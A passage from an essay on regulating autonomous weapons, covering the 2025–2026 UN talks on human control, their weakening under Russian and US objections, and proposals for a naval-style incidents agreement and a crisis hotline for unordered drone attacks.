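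The drafts required human involvement but were rather flexible about its form. The expert group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control." A later draft mentioned a "chain of human command and control", and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) replied that such chains must always be human. A chain of command can lead up to a president, but the phrase does not require the president to make any particular decision.

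By September 2026 delegates were using the phrase "control and human judgment", so it is no longer clear that the control has to be human. Turkey stated for the record that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. At a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose its form. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced major changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still judged the expert group's report a sufficient basis for a treaty.

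The next step was a conference in November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on binding rules. *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported on the opening day that the United States and Russia looked set to resist. Any one of the convention's 128 members can block a decision under its consensus rule.

Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the text was weakened during the UN talks. A majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, diplomats had put every important phrase in brackets. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia still objected. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.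 Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives a similar account of the result. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty.

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. This may have been a tactic, but if it was true, Russia kept closer political control over its diplomats' wording in Geneva than many governments keep over their drones at sea.

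The treaty's supporters could now avoid the veto by negotiating outside the convention, as others did with anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would do little about a clash between their forces.

### Rules for encounters

Horowitz makes a more modest proposal, an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on a 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies, whose ships had often harassed and sometimes hit each other in the 1960s. The 1972 agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, signal their manoeuvres, and not aim guns or missile launchers at passing ships. The navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés, and officers from both sides met every year to review them.

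Horowitz's version would give governments a forum to share information about how they deploy military systems that use machine learning. It could build on existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea. Near the reef, the two navies might also agree on a minimum distance between armed drones, a radio signal that identifies a vessel as uncrewed, and a ban on practice attack runs.

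These rules cover how machines behave and don't require a human or political decision in any particular encounter. Officers could run most of the system, but politicians would have to agree to it and then make their navies obey. The agreement would reduce the number of dangerous encounters between opposing systems.

Cheating is less of a problem here than in a ban on software, because each side can see a drone that comes too close. The secrecy objection is also weaker, because a navy has to reveal only how near its drones will come, not how they choose targets. A rival could still use that information to shelter its ships just outside the line. No such rule stops a government that wants an incident. In February 1988, with the 1972 agreement in force, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea.

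### A hotline for an attack that nobody ordered

On September 29, 2022, a Russian fighter released a missile near a British surveillance plane over the Black Sea. The British defence secretary, Ben Wallace, wrote to his Russian counterpart, and on October 10 Moscow replied that the aircraft had malfunctioned. Wallace told Parliament that Britain did not consider the incident a deliberate escalation, and the flights resumed with fighter escorts. A year later the BBC reported that the pilot had misunderstood an order and believed he had permission to fire. If so, Moscow's explanation was false, though it correctly implied that nobody in authority had wanted the launch.

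The missile missed, so the British government could wait 11 days for an answer. Suppose instead that an American drone sinks a Chinese patrol boat, and neither government ordered an attack. A hotline would help only if the American president first ordered the other drones to stop. The president could then tell Xi that the attack was unauthorised and promise something China can check, such as that every American drone will be 50 kilometres east of the reef within the hour. Chinese radar would show whether the drones had moved. The president could also warn Xi that a few might not receive the recall, which would help if some stayed. The two sides could arrange a search for survivors, and the United States could later hand over part of the drone's records.

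The withdrawal matters more than the explanation, because a government that had attacked on purpose would be reluctant to give up the position it had just gained.

A hotline also requires someone to answer it. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001, Chinese officials did not return the American ambassador's calls for hours. After the 2023 balloon incident, China's defense minister declined to speak to the American defense secretary. According to American officials, Beijing believes such arrangements encourage American ships and aircraft to take more risks near China. That objection has some force, and one answer would be to combine the hotline with an agreement to keep farther away.

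Speed is the harder problem. If two swarms of 300 drones each lose 20 a minute, both will be destroyed in 15 minutes. A call that takes 20 minutes to reach a leader who understands the situation would come too late to stop that fight, but it might keep the warships from joining in. Rivals could agree beforehand that after any exchange of fire, their drones will withdraw and defend only themselves until the two governments have spoken. Each navy would worry that the other's drones would keep shooting, so the agreement might have to let drones return fire while they withdraw.
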